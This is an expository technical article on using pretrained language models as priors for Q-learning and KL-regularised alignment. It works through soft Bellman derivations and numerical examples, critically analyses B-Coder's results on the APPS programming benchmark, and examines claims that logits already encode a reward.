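# Pretrained language models as priors for Q-learning and other value-based alignment methods

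## Text generation as a decision problem, and the base model as a prior

Value-based reinforcement learning trains a system to predict how much reward will follow each available action. The system then uses those predictions to choose what to do. Q-learning is the best-known method of this kind. Watkins and Dayan gave an early account of it in 1992, and in 2013 a neural network version learned to play Atari video games. Applied to a language model, Q-learning would estimate, for each possible next word, how good the finished text will be.

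Few developers train language models with value-based methods. Alignment training, which moves a model's behaviour towards what people want from it, usually adjusts the model's word probabilities directly. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe value-based methods as largely unexplored in their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. One advantage of these methods is that they can learn from text the model did not write itself, such as human answers or the output of an earlier version. However, learning value predictions from scratch is infeasible for language. Recent methods therefore draw on the base model, which can already write. The base model is the pretrained or supervised fine-tuned language model from which alignment training starts.

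### The token-level decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To treat this as a decision problem, let the state s be the text so far, including the prompt, and let the action a be the next token. The new state s′ is the old text with that token added. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, so a language model is already a policy over next tokens. As Yang and colleagues point out, the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token.

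The reward r(s,a) is a number that scores an action. For text it is typically zero until the last token, because a half-written answer is hard to grade. *B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gave +1.0 to a program that passed all its tests, −0.3 to one that failed any test, −0.6 to one that would not run and −1.0 to one that would not compile. When no such test exists, developers use a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Training adjusts the network until the difference between two scores predicts which response the person preferred (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

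The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. The value function, V(s), is the total expected from state s before any choice of token. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose a half-written program has a value of 0.2 on the scale above, and one particular next token lifts the expectation to 0.6. That token has an advantage of 0.4. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together across time:

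Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

Reinforcement learning often multiplies future reward by a discount factor below one, but the factor is one in nearly all language-model training, and the formulas here omit it.

Q-learning turns the Bellman equation into a training rule. Each update uses a recorded state, the token chosen there, the reward and the next state. It adds the reward to the highest current Q-value in the next state to form a target, then moves the estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards that target. Because the target doesn't depend on which token came next in the recorded text, Q-learning can use off-policy data, meaning text produced by people, another model or an earlier version of the same model.

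The usual comparison is with two other methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, estimates each token's advantage using a learned value function, and makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. It limits the size of each step so that the policy stays near the one that generated the samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling. It widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response relative to a fixed copy of the base model. In theory, it has the same optimum as PPO with a penalty for departing from that copy. According to Yang and colleagues, the default in 2026 is a third method, policy-gradient training that uses no learned value function and scores several sampled answers to a prompt against one another.

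### Why Q-learning from nothing fails on text

A language model chooses among 32,000 to 150,000 tokens at each step, compared with a handful of joystick moves in an Atari game, and every token written multiplies the number of possible states by the vocabulary size. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the search space for a sentence of T words as W^T, where W is the vocabulary size. With 10,000 words and 20 positions, both within the paper's ranges, there are 10^80 possible sentences, too many for a table to hold a Q-value for each. A neural network can generalise from one state to another, but it still has to learn from the tiny share of texts it sees.

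The reward comes only at the last token, which also makes learning harder. A policy that picks tokens at random will practically never write a program that compiles, so nearly every episode earns −1.0 and the value estimates can't separate good choices from bad ones. Human examples help only partly, because their reward also comes at the last token and a one-step update carries it back a single position. In a 500-token answer, the reward takes about 500 rounds of updates to reach the first token, and each round builds on estimates that may still be wrong. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) lists this reliance on other estimates as a source of instability, along with the sparse reward and the slow updates caused by a large vocabulary.

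Taking the highest Q-value creates a subtler problem. Early estimates are noisy, and the highest of 20,000 noisy estimates is very likely to be too high. In a game, the system would try the overrated action, find that it was poor and correct the estimate. A system learning from a fixed set of recorded texts can't do this, so the errors persist and spread back to the estimates for earlier words. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, encountered this problem when they trained chatbots with a 20,000-word vocabulary on logged conversations.

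Yu and colleagues showed the failure directly by running a standard deep Q-learning method on a collection of programming problems. They left out their two remedies, a Q-function that starts from a language model and a more cautious form of the Bellman update. The programs got steadily worse during training, even on the training problems, which means the method was failing to learn at all rather than overfitting.

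The large vocabulary also causes problems for policy-gradient training. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that it was a core cause of instability, and reported steadier training when they masked all but the more probable tokens at each step. But policy-gradient methods can easily avoid starting from scratch, because a language model is already a policy and training can begin from it. Ranzato and colleagues did this in 2015, and it has been normal practice since. Q-learning needs a Q-function, which no earlier stage of training produces. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call this a key barrier to value-based methods for language. They address it using the objective that most alignment training already uses.

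### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

Maximising reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. It follows from the objective itself, so a better reward model or better exploration would not prevent it.

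The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is a fixed copy of the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a given state it equals the average, over tokens drawn from the trained policy, of the log-ratio log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Training then maximises

E[ Σ r(s,a) − β Σ KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s)) ]

where the sums run over the tokens of a response and the KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Values that count both the reward and the penalty are soft, or KL-regularised, values. In what follows Q(s,a) includes the penalties at later tokens but not the one for choosing a itself.

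This objective has an exact solution, which a few lines suffice to derive. At state s, with Q known, the policy should maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) ]

Since Q equals β log exp(Q/β), the bracket can be written as a single logarithm:

−β log[ π(a|s) / (π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)) ]

The products π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) do not generally sum to one over the tokens. Call their sum Z(s), divide each product by it, and the result is a proper probability distribution, π\*. The quantity to maximise becomes

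β log Z(s) − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π\*(·|s))

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimum, and the value of the state is what remains:

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

To solve the whole problem, one starts at the end of the text, where Q is simply the reward, computes V there, and works backwards with the Bellman equation. Nobody can do this for real text, of course, given the number of states. But the formula supplies what Q-learning lacked, a route from a policy to a Q-function. Taking logarithms gives

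β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

so the log-ratio of the optimal policy, multiplied by β, is the advantage.

An example with three tokens shows the trade-off between the reference policy and the Q-values. The reference policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their Q-values are 0, 1 and 2, so the most probable token under the base model has the lowest Q-value.

| Token | π_ref | Q | π\* at β = 5 | π\* at β = 1 | π\* at β = 0.5 |
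|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| V(s) | | | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.02 |

(Rounding keeps some columns from summing to exactly one.)

At β = 1 the unnormalised weights are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × e and 0.1 × e², or about 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. They sum to 1.98, and dividing by this sum gives the fourth column of numbers. Token C is only slightly more probable than token A, although its Q-value is higher by two. The average Q-value rises from 0.40 under the reference policy to 1.02, and subtracting the penalty of 0.34 gives V(s) = 0.68. At β = 0.5 the penalty is weak enough that C gets most of the probability. As β grows without limit, V(s) falls to the reference policy's average of 0.40, and as β shrinks to zero, V(s) rises to 2, the maximum that ordinary Q-learning would use.

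If the reference policy gives a token zero probability, that probability stays at zero for any Q-value and any β. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. A token with a reference probability of one in a million needs a Q-value about 13.8β higher than that of a near-certain token to become equally likely. The method therefore depends on coverage, the degree to which the base model gives non-negligible probability to good outputs.

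### The Bayesian reading

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule: a starting probability, multiplied by a factor that measures the evidence and then rescaled. Korbak and colleagues made this reading explicit for whole texts. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O for whether a text meets the standard that the reward expresses, and set the probability of "yes" for a text x to exp(r(x)/β). (This requires rewards of zero or below, but subtracting a constant from every reward changes nothing in the solution.) Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts, given that they meet the standard:

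π\*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the optimal policy is the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the result the same way, with the reward specifying the log-likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that follows the derivation above, with a whole text in place of a token. When the reward is all-or-nothing, the posterior is the base model with some texts removed. For example, if a chatbot must never curse, the posterior gives texts with curses zero probability and keeps all other texts in their original proportions.

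The same interpretation applies to each token, with exp(Q/β) as the likelihood. If reward arrives only at the end, repeatedly substituting the Bellman equation into the formula for V shows that exp(Q(s,a)/β) is the average of exp(r/β) over the texts the reference policy might write after token a. In terms of O, it is the probability that the text will meet the standard if the base model finishes it. If the base model's continuations succeed 20% of the time after one token and 60% after another, the optimal policy triples the base model's odds of choosing the second token over the first.

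We can compute the likelihood for a whole text directly from the reward. The likelihood for a single token is harder to get because it averages over every possible ending, so it isn't known in advance. Learning Q means learning this token-level likelihood. The base model already provides the prior and can generate sample endings, but the evidence about how good those endings are still has to come from the reward.

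Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward maximisation degenerates without the KL term, while some methods that match a target distribution work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak adds in his thesis that a reward that includes the KL penalty changes whenever the policy changes, unlike a standard reward. The argument has some force against plain reward maximisation but much less against value-based methods, because the token-level posterior is the solution of the soft Bellman equation, and one still has to compute it.

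Proponents of this reading concede that it has limits. It gives little help in choosing β, which the developer sets to determine how strongly a given reward counts as evidence. It also does not explain why expected reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. And it describes the optimum, which a finite training run may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that in practice an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training early at the same divergence.

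### Two conventions for Q

Papers on this subject use the letter Q for two different quantities, and a reader who moves between them can easily be misled. Brown and colleagues leave the reference policy out of Q, as the formulas above do. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, fold it in. Their quantity, written Q′ here, is

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)

Both lead to the same policy and the same V.

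| | Reference left out (Q) | Reference folded in (Q′) |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman equation | Q = r + V(s′) | Q′ = r + β log π_ref + V(s′) |
| Optimal policy | π_ref exp((Q − V)/β) | exp((Q′ − V)/β) |
| Three tokens at β = 1 | 0, 1, 2 | −0.36, −0.61, −0.30 |
| With zero reward | 0 for every token | β log π_ref |

Q measures how promising a token is under the reward and the later penalties, and Q′ also includes the token's probability under the base model. In the three-token example, token B has the second-highest Q, but its probability under the base model is so low that it has the lowest Q′.

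The last row of the table gives the clearest sense in which a language model is a prior over Q-functions. If there is no reward, the best policy copies the reference policy and incurs no penalty, so V is zero everywhere and Q′ is β log π_ref. In the folded convention, the base model therefore already contains the correct Q-function for zero reward. Its logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities, equal log π_ref up to a constant for each state. Reward then moves Q′ away from this starting point. In the other convention, the same starting point is a Q-function of zero, and Q contains none of the base model's knowledge.

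The choice makes no difference at the optimum, but it can matter in training. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) derived both versions and compared them on melodies, with a small recurrent network as the base model and rules of music theory as the reward. Only 0.6% of notes fell outside the key when the learned function included the prior, compared with 28.7% when the prior was left out and multiplied back in at generation. Listeners liked the melodies from the second version less, though both versions beat the base model. The second version also stayed closer to the base model's probabilities, so the two runs had in effect traded off reward and penalty differently. The experiment used only 38 actions and networks that are long out of date, so it is weak evidence about which convention suits a modern language model, and both remain in use.

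### Three uses of the prior

Value-based methods can use the base model to initialise the Q-function, so that learning starts from a model that already produces competent text. They can use it as the reference policy in the update equation, so that every target includes a penalty for departing from it. Or they can keep it frozen and use it to generate candidate tokens or whole texts, which a separately learned value function then ranks or reweights.

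The base model is a prior in the Bayesian sense only in the second and third uses, because only in those is it part of the solution. An initial Q-function is a starting point, which enough training can erase. Researchers call all of these uses priors. For example, Rafailov and colleagues describe the work of Yu and colleagues as using pretrained models as priors for Q-learning, although that work relies mainly on initialisation.

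The 2019 chatbot study by Jaques and colleagues includes an early test of all three. They initialised every Q-network with the weights of a pretrained dialogue model and trained it on 14,232 logged exchanges. People then talked to the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a maximum total of 35. The chatbot that used initialisation alone scored 11.9. It had learned to ask a question in every turn and to fill each reply to its 30-token limit, in sentences that made little sense. Adding the pretrained model as a reference raised the total to between 14.0 and 14.7, depending on the variant. Choosing the word with the highest Q-value from candidates generated by the pretrained model scored lowest, at 10.6.

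The low score for proposals is weak evidence against that use. The Q-network that ranked the proposals was trained without the reference term and had drifted far from realistic language, so its ranking of sensible words was unreliable. The experiment also left out one component of the original method because it did not apply to discrete words. The reference term improved results over the other Q-learning variants. Compared with the pretrained model, however, the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions from users but earned no better ratings for quality. The paper attributes this to rewards that captured only part of what makes a conversation good.

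## Starting a Q-function from a language model's logits

B-Coder, a program-writing system (Yu et al., 2023; ICLR 2024), shows how a base model can initialise a Q-function.

Programming suits Q-learning because rewards are easy to compute and off-policy data is plentiful. A computer can grade a program by running tests on it, and APPS, the benchmark of 10,000 programming problems that B-Coder used, has about 23 correct human solutions per problem. Basic policy-gradient methods need fresh samples from the current policy, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding programs from other sources lowered performance. Q-learning can use such programs if it starts from a reasonable Q-function.

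### From logits to Q-values

Some reinforcement learning methods get their policy by applying a softmax to the Q-function. The softmax exponentiates each value and divides by the sum:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/β)

A language model turns its logits ℓ(s,a) into probabilities in the same way, with β equal to one. So if we set Q(s,a) = βℓ(s,a), the Q-function's policy is the language model. Here β is only a temperature (B-Coder writes it as α), because B-Coder's objective has no KL penalty. Earlier in 2023, Yu and Zhang used the same idea to rebuild a Q-function from a pretrained policy for non-language tasks.

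B-Coder splits the Q-function into an advantage, which depends on the token, and a state value, which doesn't:

A(s,a) = β[ℓ(s,a) − max_b ℓ(s,b)]

Q(s,a) = A(s,a) + V(s)

The advantages come directly from the base model's logits, and the state values V(s) come from a new output called the value head. The base model's most likely token has an advantage of zero and every other token has a negative advantage, so V(s) is the Q-value of the most likely token.

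Applying the softmax to Q/β recovers the base model's distribution. The largest logit and V(s)/β appear in every token's exponent, so they cancel, leaving exp ℓ(s,a) divided by its sum over all tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, B-Coder therefore generates text exactly as the base model does, whatever the value head outputs.

These starting advantages equal β log π_ref up to a constant in each state. With a KL penalty, β log π_ref would be the correct folded Q-function for zero reward. But B-Coder has no such penalty, so its objective doesn't justify the starting values. They measure how likely each token is in code, and training has to turn them into predictions of test results.

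### The free constant in each state

Pretraining determines only the differences between the logits in a state, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the token probabilities unchanged. This number doesn't affect the policy, but it does affect whether the logits satisfy the Bellman equation when they are used as Q-values.

The table shows the Q-values of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 under two choices of V(s), with β = 1.

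| Token | Logit | Advantage | Q if V(s) = 1 | Q if V(s) = −4 | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | −4 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −1 | −6 | 0.09 |

Suppose a recorded program continues with token B, and the target for that step is −0.3, the reward for a program that runs but fails a test. In the first case Q(s,B) is too high by 0.3, for a squared error of 0.09. In the second it is too low by 4.7, for a squared error of 22.09. The two Q-functions describe the same policy, but training would push Q(s,B) down in the first case and up in the second, with a gradient about sixteen times as large in the second.

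Q(s,B) contains both V(s) and the gap between the logits of B and A, so gradient descent changes both. With V(s) at −4, training would make B more likely, even though B leads to a program that fails. The error comes entirely from the state value, but it damages the base model's ranking of tokens. Yu and colleagues therefore train the value head first.

Nothing in pretraining makes the constant the same in every state. If it were the same, it would cancel between Q(s,a) and the value of the next state, and would show up only at the last token, where the target is the reward alone.

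A method that learns from preference pairs can leave the constant free. Rafailov and colleagues show that Q-functions differing only in the constant added in each state imply the same preferences between responses. If c(s) is the constant added in state s, the implied reward for each token changes by c(s) − c(s′), where s′ is the next state. Over a whole response, these changes add up to the constant at the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when they are compared. B-Coder can't leave the constant free, because it has to match rewards that the tests fix.

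### Training in two stages

In the first stage, B-Coder freezes the advantages and trains only the state values, minimising the squared difference between Q(s,a) and its Bellman target. This stage took 18,000 gradient steps. The value network has its own copy of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the output. It shares a frozen encoder, which reads the problem, with the rest of the system.

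The second stage trains the logits and a correction to the state value for 10,000 steps. The correction starts at zero so that the Q-function is unchanged when the stage begins. The first value network stays frozen, which Yu and colleagues found more stable than continuing to update it.

Both stages used the same data. For each training problem, the team combined the human solutions with 256 programs sampled from the starting model, for a total of about 278. They drew half of each training batch from each source so that the model's programs would not greatly outnumber the human solutions.

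Research outside language modelling supports training the critic (the network that estimates values) before fine-tuning the policy. According to *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), a randomly initialised critic gives such poor signals that a good pretrained policy gets worse. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pretrained policy, starts with a new critic and calibrates it in a short warm-up before fine-tuning. Among language-model methods, Q-SFT (2024) instead learns Q-values as weighted token probabilities, and ShiQ (2025) shifts the Q-function so that the base model's logits are a suitable starting point.

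### A mismatch of scale

Training the value head fixes the constant in each state, but the scale can still be wrong, because logits measure log-probability and Q-values are supposed to measure reward. Rewards in APPS range only from −1 to +1, and gaps between logits are often much larger than that range. B-Coder set β to 1 in all its experiments, so a gap of five logits counted as a loss of five points of reward.

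Suppose the last token of a correct human solution is five logits below the base model's top-ranked token, and its target Q-value is +1. B-Coder caps state values at 1, the highest possible reward, so training the value head can't raise this token's Q-value above −4 while the advantages are frozen.

Training the logits until they fully satisfied their Bellman equation would cause the opposite problem. Correct Q-values would all lie between −1 and +1, so no advantage would be below −2. At β = 1, the best token would then be at most e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the worst. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, if one token were good and the other 31,999 were as bad as possible, the good token would have a probability of only about one in 4,300, and the model would write gibberish.

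B-Coder avoids this partly because training is short and changes Q-values only along recorded programs. It also adds two supervised terms to the loss. One, weighted 0.5, is ordinary next-token training on human solutions. The other, weighted 0.1, pushes the advantages of human-written tokens towards zero, on the reasoning that no token can be better than one in a correct program. Both terms keep the model close to competent code without using the Bellman equation. A smaller β would have reduced the mismatch at both ends, but the paper doesn't report trying one.

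### A more cautious Bellman target

Where ordinary Q-learning takes the highest Q-value in the next state, B-Coder uses the Q-value of the token that the starting model considers most likely there:

Ordinary target: r(s,a) + max_b Q(s′,b)

Conservative target: r(s,a) + Q(s′,b\*), where b\* is the base model's favourite token in s′

The paper also multiplies the second term by a discount factor of 0.999, which slightly favours shorter programs. Yu and colleagues call the second rule a conservative Bellman operator. In the three-token example from the previous section, the ordinary target would use 2, the highest Q-value. The conservative target would use 0, the value of the most probable token, which is lower than even the base model's average.

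This rule needs less data coverage. The ordinary target takes the maximum over all 32,000 or so tokens, and nearly all of their Q-values are guesses because the data contains no program that continues with those tokens. This can lead to the overestimation described earlier. The conservative target needs only one Q-value per state, for a token that the base model would write. The data is more likely to include that token, since most of the recorded programs came from the base model. And because the choice of token doesn't depend on the Q-values, the rule doesn't favor tokens whose Q-values are overestimated.

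Yu and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying this rule converges to a single Q-function. Ordinary Q-learning has the same guarantee when the discount factor is below one, so the practical advantage is how well a limited dataset can approximate each update.

The drawback of the conservative rule is its less ambitious goal. It learns how good a token is if the base model then completes the program by always choosing its most probable token. A policy that picks the best token under these values should do at least as well as the base model does when it writes that way. But the policy can miss a token that helps only if a later choice also differs from the base model's most probable token.

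Suppose a token begins a recursive solution. The base model's most likely continuation contains a bug and would earn −0.3, while its second most likely would pass every test and earn +1. Ordinary Q-learning would eventually give the first token a value of +1, but the conservative rule gives it −0.3, so the policy may never begin the recursive solution. B-Coder keeps the original guide throughout, though one could replace it with the improved model and repeat the process.

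### Results on APPS

The clearest evidence for the initialisation and the conservative target comes from Yu and colleagues' training curves. Plain deep Q-learning got steadily worse during training, but the initialisation stabilised it, and the conservative target helped further. The curves show the percentage of training problems solved, on a scale from about 20% to 35%. The system's success rate on new problems, which the curves don't show, was about a tenth of that.

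The run labelled "without initialisation" presumably still started from pretrained weights and lacked only the Q-function built from the logits. A network with random weights would solve none of the problems, so it couldn't appear on that scale. If so, the comparison shows that pretrained weights aren't enough on their own, and that how one turns them into a Q-function matters.

The main test used 5,000 new problems from APPS. Its measure, pass@k, is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k submitted programs passes all the hidden tests. The table compares B-Coder with three policy-gradient systems from 2022 and 2023, each built on a T5 model (an encoder-decoder network) with 770 million parameters. None of these systems used the example tests in the problem descriptions.

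| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | 2.20 | 3.10 | 17.78 |
| PPOCoder | 1.74 | 3.56 | 17.77 |
| RLTF | 1.45 | 3.78 | 19.92 |
| B-Coder | 2.30 | 3.80 | 18.12 |

These scores are only of historical interest because the models are small and years out of date. Even for 2023, B-Coder's lead at pass@1 was slight. It solved 115 problems to CodeRL's 110, and chance alone could easily move either figure by about ten.

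Yu and colleagues put more weight on how little reward design B-Coder needed. B-Coder used only the four-level test reward, while the other systems added learned reward models, error locations or measures of similarity to human code. With the test reward alone, CodeRL scored 1.62% and RLTF 1.37%.

However, B-Coder started from a public CodeRL checkpoint rather than an ordinary pretrained model. In the repository for *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) list only one code-writing checkpoint fine-tuned on APPS, and it had already been through CodeRL's full reinforcement learning. The "base model" in this experiment had therefore probably already been trained with policy gradients. B-Coder probably also inherited the benefit of CodeRL's learned reward model, so 1.62% is not a fair baseline for it.

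### The gain from training and the gain from ranking

B-Coder's 2.30% doesn't describe the first program it writes. For each problem, the system sampled 256 programs, ranked them and submitted the top one. To rank them, it used a reward function that it recovered from the Q-function by running the Bellman equation backwards:

r̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

The score of a program is the sum of r̃ over its tokens. Deriving rewards from a Q-function is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and here it takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes both quantities as it generates the program. On average, correct programs scored highest, followed by those that failed a test, those that crashed and those that would not compile, which matches the order of the true rewards.

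An appendix to the paper reports results without the ranking, and another experiment applies B-Coder's ranking to programs written by CodeRL. Le and colleagues obtained CodeRL's published 2.20% with beam search, which keeps several partial programs at once and looks for the most probable complete one. Greedy decoding takes only the most likely token at each step.

| Model that wrote the program | How the program was chosen | pass@1 |
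|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | Random sample (temperature 0.6) | 1.29 |
| CodeRL | Greedy decoding | 1.60 |
| CodeRL | B-Coder's ranking of 256 samples | 2.04 |
| CodeRL | Beam search | 2.20 |
| B-Coder | Greedy decoding | 1.60 |
| B-Coder | B-Coder's ranking of 256 samples | 2.30 |

Under greedy decoding, B-Coder and CodeRL both score 1.60%. If B-Coder did start from the released CodeRL model, these scores compare the same model before and after value-based training, and the training did not improve its greedy accuracy. With more samples and without ranking, B-Coder scored lower than CodeRL at pass@5 (2.88% against 3.28%) but higher at pass@100 (9.18% against 8.76%).

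Ranking the samples improved results more than training the program writer did. It raised the score of CodeRL's samples by 0.75 percentage points, from 1.29% to 2.04%, and by 0.68 points at a lower sampling temperature. With the same ranking applied to both models' samples, B-Coder's scored 0.26 points higher, a difference of 13 problems. The gain from training was therefore somewhere between zero and about a quarter of a point.

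It's fair to count the ranking as part of the method, since value-based training produces it. The ranking also worked on MBPP, a set of simpler Python problems that B-Coder hadn't trained on, where it raised pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.1% at the lowest temperature tested.

On APPS, though, B-Coder ranked a correct program first in only about a fifth of the cases where it had generated one. When Yu and colleagues used the hidden tests to pick from the same candidates instead, the success rate rose to 11.06%. Filtering candidates with the example tests in the problem description helped far more than the ranking did. With 1,000 candidates filtered this way, B-Coder reached 8.04% and CodeRL 7.71%.

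It's also unclear how much the ranking owes to learned values. Since Q(s,a) is A(s,a) + V(s), the recovered reward for a token is A(s,a) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add this up over a program, each state value cancels with the next, leaving the value of the prompt plus the sum of the advantages. The prompt is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on

Σ A(s,a) = β Σ [log π(a|s) − log max_b π(b|s)]

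This measures how far each token's log-probability falls below that of the model's most likely token. The discount factor leaves a small remainder, about a thousandth of the sum of the state values. The plotted scores fit this reading because they run from about −50 to 0, whereas the true rewards run from −1 to +1.

The ranking therefore roughly measures a program's probability under the fine-tuned model. Beam search also looks for probable programs, and it raised CodeRL's score by a similar amount without any Q-function. Yu and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one based on ordinary likelihood, so we can't tell whether Bellman training gave the ranking any information beyond what the model's probabilities already contained.

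## Whether pretrained logits already measure value

B-Coder started from pretrained logits and trained them to predict test results. Several other papers argue that the logits are already a Q-function, and that one can recover a reward from them without further training. This argument relies partly on a mathematical identity that holds for any network with a softmax output, and partly on an assumption about the people who wrote the training text.

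### Every language model is optimal for some reward

Most of these papers use soft values with an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probability over many tokens. Apart from a constant for each token, this is the same as a KL penalty whose reference policy makes all tokens equally likely. With β set to one, the formulas derived earlier become

π\*(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

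Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level process. To get from a reward to its Q-function, one starts at the end of the text and works backwards, and each step has a single answer. To get from a Q-function to its reward, one rearranges the Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

Two different rewards can't have the same Q-function. Because text only grows, there is always a last position at which the rewards differ. All the values after that position are the same, so the Q-values at that position must differ. The proof would fail in a process that can return to an earlier state.

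We can use a language model's logits ℓ(s,a) as Q-values, as B-Coder does. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives a reward for which the model is already the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

The same is true of a network with random weights. It outputs gibberish, and the formula gives a reward under which that gibberish is optimal. The correspondence therefore doesn't show whether people would endorse the reward.

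### Next-token training as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Generalist Reward Models*, based on how the logits are trained. Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. They argue that next-token training already does this, so any model trained this way contains a general-purpose reward model.

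Their derivation uses the maximum-entropy form of the problem. It seeks a reward under which human text scores well compared with the best that any policy could achieve. For one human-written response, the first quantity is the sum of its rewards. The second, counting the entropy bonus, is V(s₁), the value of the prompt. So the aim is to maximise

Σ r(s,a) − V(s₁)

Now replace each reward with Q(s,a) − V(s′). The value after the last token is zero, and the remaining values, together with V(s₁), supply exactly one −V(s) for each token. The expression becomes

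Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] = Σ log π(a|s)

This is the log-likelihood that next-token training maximises, so the logits of a trained model are a solution to the inverse problem. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

The algebra is right, but it works only because nothing restricts the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty on the reward, which helps choose among the many rewards that explain the same examples. Without that penalty, the constant in each state can take any value. *Beyond Imitation* also proves that the error in the recovered reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but the proof assumes a strongly convex penalty, which the equivalence leaves out.

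To connect the recovered reward with what people want, Li and colleagues assume that the people who wrote the training text were following the optimal soft policy for the true reward. This strong assumption means that the true reward of a response equals the log-probability that people would write it, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A popular misconception would then have a higher true reward than a correct answer that few people know.

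Given the assumption, their first theorem limits the error in using the recovered reward to predict the probability that people would prefer one response to another. The error is at most Hε/2, where H is the response length and ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability and the human authors' for any token in any state. With 500 tokens and a gap of only 0.01, the limit is 2.5. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for responses of ordinary length unless the model's log-probabilities match the human authors' almost exactly.

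### The recovered reward ranks responses by likelihood

Since ℓ(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), the recovered reward for one token is

r(s,a) = ℓ(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

As with B-Coder's recovered reward, the later state values cancel over a whole response y to a prompt x, leaving only the value of the prompt:

Σ r(s,a) = log π(y|x) + V(x)

A two-token example shows the cancellation. At the prompt, token A has a logit of 2 and token B has a logit of 0. After A, tokens C and D both have logits of 1. After B, C has a logit of 3 and D has a logit of 0.

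| Response | Reward, first token | Reward, second token | Total | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 | −0.82 |
| A D | 0.31 | 1 | 1.31 | −0.82 |
| B C | −3.05 | 3 | −0.05 | −2.18 |
| B D | −3.05 | 0 | −3.05 | −5.18 |

Every total exceeds the log-probability by 2.13, which is V at the prompt, so the totals rank responses to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them. Only the totals are meaningful, because the free constant in each state can shift reward from one token to the next without changing the model's behaviour. C's reward is three times as large after B as after A, for example, but that ratio depends on the choice of constants.

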